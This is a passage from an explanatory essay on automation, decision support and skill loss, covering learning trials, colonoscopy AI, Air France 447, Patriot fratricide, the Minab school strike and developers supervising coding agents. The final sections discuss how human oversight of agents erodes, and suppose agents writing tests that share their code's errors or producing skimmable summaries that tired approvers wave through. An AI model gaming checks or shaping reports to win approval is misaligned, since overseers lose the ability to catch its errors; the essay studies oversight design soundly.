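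The trial by Maier and colleagues offers some support for giving people feedback on how they use a language-model assistant while learning. The feedback did not stop them from asking for complete answers, but it made them less likely to do so repeatedly. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for those with it.

Maier and colleagues also tried awarding ten points for a correct solution if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, but one point if they had asked for the complete answer. People consulted the assistant less, but they did not do significantly better on the test. An employer who only discourages use of a machine may therefore reduce its use without improving skill. Withholding full solutions worked better for the high-school students, but a hospital could hardly do that in an emergency,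 when the doctor may need the answer.

For medicine, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate tracking of performance with and without AI. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether such a schedule preserves skill. Even if it doesn't, a hospital could use the separate records to spot a decline in unaided performance before the software failed.

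If the machine helps doctors, some patients will get worse care when doctors work without it. In the Norwegian study, less experienced doctors found growths in about eight more patients per hundred with AI than before they had it. If such a doctor did one examination in ten without AI, they would miss growths in a little under one more patient per hundred. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so by this measure their patients would be no worse off if they worked without it. A hospital could therefore introduce unaided practice with experienced doctors first, and give trainees more of theirs on recorded or simulated examinations.

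### Comparing information with recommendations over months

None of these studies gave some people information and others recommendations, let them work that way for months, and then tested both groups without help. The life-support experiment comes closest in design, but its students used their aids for just two hours. The nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina measured what people learned, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

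A direct comparison could build on the flight-planning experiment. One group would use a computer that calculates time and fuel for any route they consider, and a second would use one that also recommends a route. A third would plan by hand, and a fourth would do no planning, to separate the effect of the machine from ordinary forgetting. After several months, the experimenters would test everyone on both calculating and choosing. Both computer groups would probably have become worse at calculating. The results would support automating information rather than decisions only if the group given recommendations had also become worse at choosing, by enough to matter when the computer fails.

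Researchers could run a similar trial in colonoscopy, where some software only marks a growth and other software also judges what kind it is. That judgement is still information in the four-function scheme, so the trial would also need software that recommends whether to remove the growth. Doctors would use software with or without these recommendations for a year, then examine patients without any software. The researchers would have to measure separately how many growths the doctors found and how well they decided which ones to remove, because the detection rate alone would not show whether doctors had become worse at deciding.

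## What accidents and studies of working supervisors show

Trials like these could measure how a year of working with a machine affects someone's skill, but they can't recreate a machine failing without warning over an ocean at night, because nobody may deliberately put people in that danger. For those situations we have to rely on accidents and on what supervisors report about their own work.

Investigators write accident reports only about failures, so the reports leave out the times an operator trusted a machine and the machine was right. A hundred reports of operators who trusted a machine would therefore not show that trust is dangerous, unless we also knew how much operators trusted the machine when nothing went wrong.

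### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

The pilots had chosen the route and altitude, but automation was performing all four functions in keeping the aircraft there. It measured the speed, compared the readings, chose small corrections and made them. When the speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The aircraft also switched to a form of flight control that no longer protected it from stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

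The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | One copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

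The copilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Both copilots knew that the speed readings had failed, but their screens showed no message that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. None of the three pilots identified the stall.

The crew had time to work out what to do, at least at first. The BEA's simulation indicated that if the copilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side with little change in altitude. But the crew had to begin with almost no understanding of what was happening, as Bainbridge had predicted.

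The pilots also got bad guidance from the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that shows which way to move the controls. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then reappeared several times. Just before the long stall warning, they began to indicate that the pilots should climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought it likely that the copilot followed the bars and that they made the stall warning less believable. This supports the concern about recommendations, because the bars showed the pilots what to do without showing why. But the flight recorder had not stored the position of the bars, so investigators had to calculate it, and they could only infer where the copilot was looking.

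A machine that only informed the crew could also have misled them, because the stall warning was unreliable. The computers treated the angle of the wings to the air as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose was correct, but it could bring the warning back. At least twice, the copilot responded to the warning by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

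The copilots may never have had the skill they appeared to have lost. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. One had almost 3,000 hours of flying experience and the other more than 6,500, but ordinary flying had not given them this practice. They resemble Bainbridge's later generation of operators more than veterans whose skills had faded.

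The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, crews kept their altitude to within about a thousand feet. So a sudden handover did not usually lead to disaster, though we can't estimate how often it would from 13 flights with usable records.

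The BEA found none of the 13 flights on which the crew had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds. Because the flights ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators could go on believing that the procedure kept the risk under control. Counting only safe flights would therefore also have been misleading, since a good outcome can hide a weak safeguard.

The BEA recommended regular practice in handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider a display showing pilots the angle at which the wings meet the air. It also questioned whether the flight director's bars should reappear by themselves. It did not ask for less automation, and its proposals would give crews more practice and better information while the autopilot continued to fly the cruise.

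### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members.

Patriot automated the first three functions to a high degree. It tracked objects, classified them and worked out which to engage. In its automatic mode it could also perform the fourth, firing while the operators watched. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that units used this mode successfully against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. It considers some automation unavoidable, because threats approach too fast and air battles have become too complicated for people to manage alone.

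The classification, which is analysis of information, failed first. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, found that another safeguard, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a crew had few independent ways to check what the software displayed.

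The operators also didn't know that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Operational tests had already shown this, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a history of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, but the finding did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they drilled routines more than they practised judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

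There are also signs of skill loss. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said some of the skills officers needed for situation awareness had "atrophied". But the briefing attributed this to 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, and officers can lose skills they are no longer taught with or without automation.

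Hawley's findings fit the theory of automation bias closely, perhaps partly because the general who requested the study was already worried about a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". He asked how the Army had got into that position, and did not want another reconstruction of what each operator did. The boards of inquiry examined those details, but their reports are classified. The public evidence therefore shows more about why crews were likely to trust a wrong classification than about what happened in the seconds before each launch.

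How common these errors were depends on whether we count them per engagement or per chance to misidentify an aircraft. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate the Army found unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and up to 40 US batteries had many chances to misidentify them, so by that measure the error was very rare. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably successful. The crews in those engagements had presumably learned the same trust in the software, and it helped them when the software was right. An operator who paused to question every classification might have let a missile through.

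A Patriot that only displayed information would still have shown the wrong label. An operator whose screen shows a missile heading for the battery will probably fire, whether or not the software recommends it. The air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury gives some reason to expect a wrong label to cause fewer mistakes than a wrong recommendation, but only if people have the time and means to doubt the label.

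The Defense Science Board and Hawley both wanted operators to have more control. Hawley defined supervision as effective only if soldiers, rather than the machine, make the final decision to fire, and added that simply going along with the machine doesn't count. The machine could still make recommendations under this definition. Effective supervision also requires better-trained crews, which would be expensive but would help under any of the designs. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, attributed the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

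### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts differ. People reportedly made the final decision to strike, so the case is evidence on whether leaving that decision to people is a sufficient safeguard.

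US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence in one display. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and, with the help of Anthropic's Claude model, ranks targets by importance.

Maven therefore went beyond providing information and helped choose actions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that the head of US Central Command said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. That description matches the permissive design.

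Press reports blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but the database did not change.

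The planners' information was therefore wrong. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some staff had relied on Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some planners relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised it would perform.

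These accounts are less well supported than one would expect from the number of articles, because several news outlets rely on the same Bloomberg report, which cites unnamed officials. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* gives much the same account but credits the *Washington Post*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so outsiders could not check these accounts against the full investigation. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, not AI, for feeding the system stale data.

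If Maven had given planners only information and no recommendations, they would still have seen the database's incorrect military label, and they might have seen it in paper files too. The case is therefore weak evidence that recommendations are dangerous, but stronger evidence that a human decision offers little protection when it is based on wrong information that nobody has checked.

Speed may have mattered more than the form of the advice. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets earlier, so that average doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target. But officials said the pace had shortened the checks, and pointed to cuts in the staff responsible for protecting civilians. The 1998 air traffic panel had warned about the same trade-off between capacity and time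 to recover.

Automating more of the information might have helped. A display could have shown when somebody last verified each site, or could have compared the database with recent images. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck intelligence and flag anything that might rule out a target. Such tools would help more if planners knew exactly which problems the tools check for. Otherwise, planners might again assume that an unflagged target had passed every check.

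Human review failed at Minab, but we can't say how well it worked overall that day. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many of the other targets had wrong labels, or how many mistakes reviewers caught in time.

### Developers who approve what an agent does

Many office jobs now also involve supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves. A coding agent may read a company's files, plan a change, edit the code and run tests. It can perform all four functions, but often asks the developer's permission before certain actions, which puts those actions at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

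Developers are useful to study because they supervise agents every day in work they know well, and researchers don't have to wait for an accident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), draws on research by Dhanorkar and others into how experienced developers oversee coding agents. The developers used shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

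Some of these shortcuts may be sensible. Reading a plan takes much less time than reading every line of code, and if the agent nearly always follows its plan, a developer loses little by relying on it. Whether this is complacency depends on how often the plan and the code differ and how much damage the differences cause. The tests deserve more suspicion, because if the agent wrote them as well as the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

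Developers have also complained publicly that approving an agent's steps is stultifying or amounts to babysitting. Mitchell and colleagues use these accounts as evidence that people struggle to stay engaged. The accounts are good evidence that some people find the work unpleasant, but people who are content with their agents have less reason to write publicly.

Self-reports also don't measure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear operators reported problems that did not show in their performance, while the high-school students who practised with ChatGPT didn't report problems that did. To find out how well developers supervise, researchers would have to count the faults developers miss in an agent's code and compare that with the number they miss in code they or their colleagues wrote.

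### Does supervising wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents can delete files or spend money, so checking the finished work may come too late, and no test beforehand can cover everything an agent might do. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it works. But that person is usually also trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool use faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for permission, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Over time, they also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

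The slogan combines two problems that need different remedies. Tiredness from approving requests sets in during a working day, and a break may cure it. Losing the ability to write or judge code would take much longer and would come from no longer doing the work rather than from supervising it. The evidence for the second problem is weaker, because the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced professionals lose skill, and most trials with language models tested learners.

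Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired supervisor may approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, and training could then produce more of them, making careless approval even easier. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened to any coding agent. The effect would also depend on how much a company relies on users' approvals compared with tests of whether the code works.

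They propose remedies that the developers of agents and the organisations that use them could adopt. An agent could make people record their own view before showing its recommendation, or offer several options instead of one. Before a risky step, it could ask what evidence would change their mind. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between supervising agents and working unaided, give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval, and stop rewarding the sheer volume of work.

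One of the more practical ideas is to let the agent take harmless actions without approval so that the supervisor can concentrate on the rest. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and only two of the requests matter, cutting the requests to 20 without losing those two would let the supervisor spend ten times as long on each. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and if they misclassify a harmful one, no human will check it.

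Another method is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the supervisor catches them. This would give an employer a rough estimate of the chance of recovery, which most arguments about when to let a machine decide lack. A developer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate from about 51% to 91%, and real errors may be harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of supervising well.

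Few of these remedies limit the machine to providing information. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing an agent's work in batches, which lets the agent make every choice in a batch before anyone looks. They mostly try to make decision automation safer for the people who supervise it. That may be more realistic than asking developers to give up agents, but they don't show that their approach would preserve as much skill as leaving more choices to people. They call for researchers to test the remedies in use.

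### Three objections

One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The paper also cites recordings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is indirect evidence about people reviewing code.

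Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools to solve the problem by showing an agent's reasoning and keeping fuller records. But they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, that the explanation may be wrong, and that no display can fix a shift that is too long. The flight-planning experiment supports their objections, because pilots who had all the weather data on their screens still accepted a bad route.

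The third objection is that better-aligned agents, which do what people intend more reliably, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules still require oversight, and that perfect agents are unrealistic. But a company could stop supervising some of an imperfect agent's work if the agent's errors cost less than the supervision does. That may already be true for changes that automated tests can check thoroughly and a developer can undo in seconds. The argument is much harder to make for an agent that can delete a customer database, because one missed error could cost more than years of careful review.
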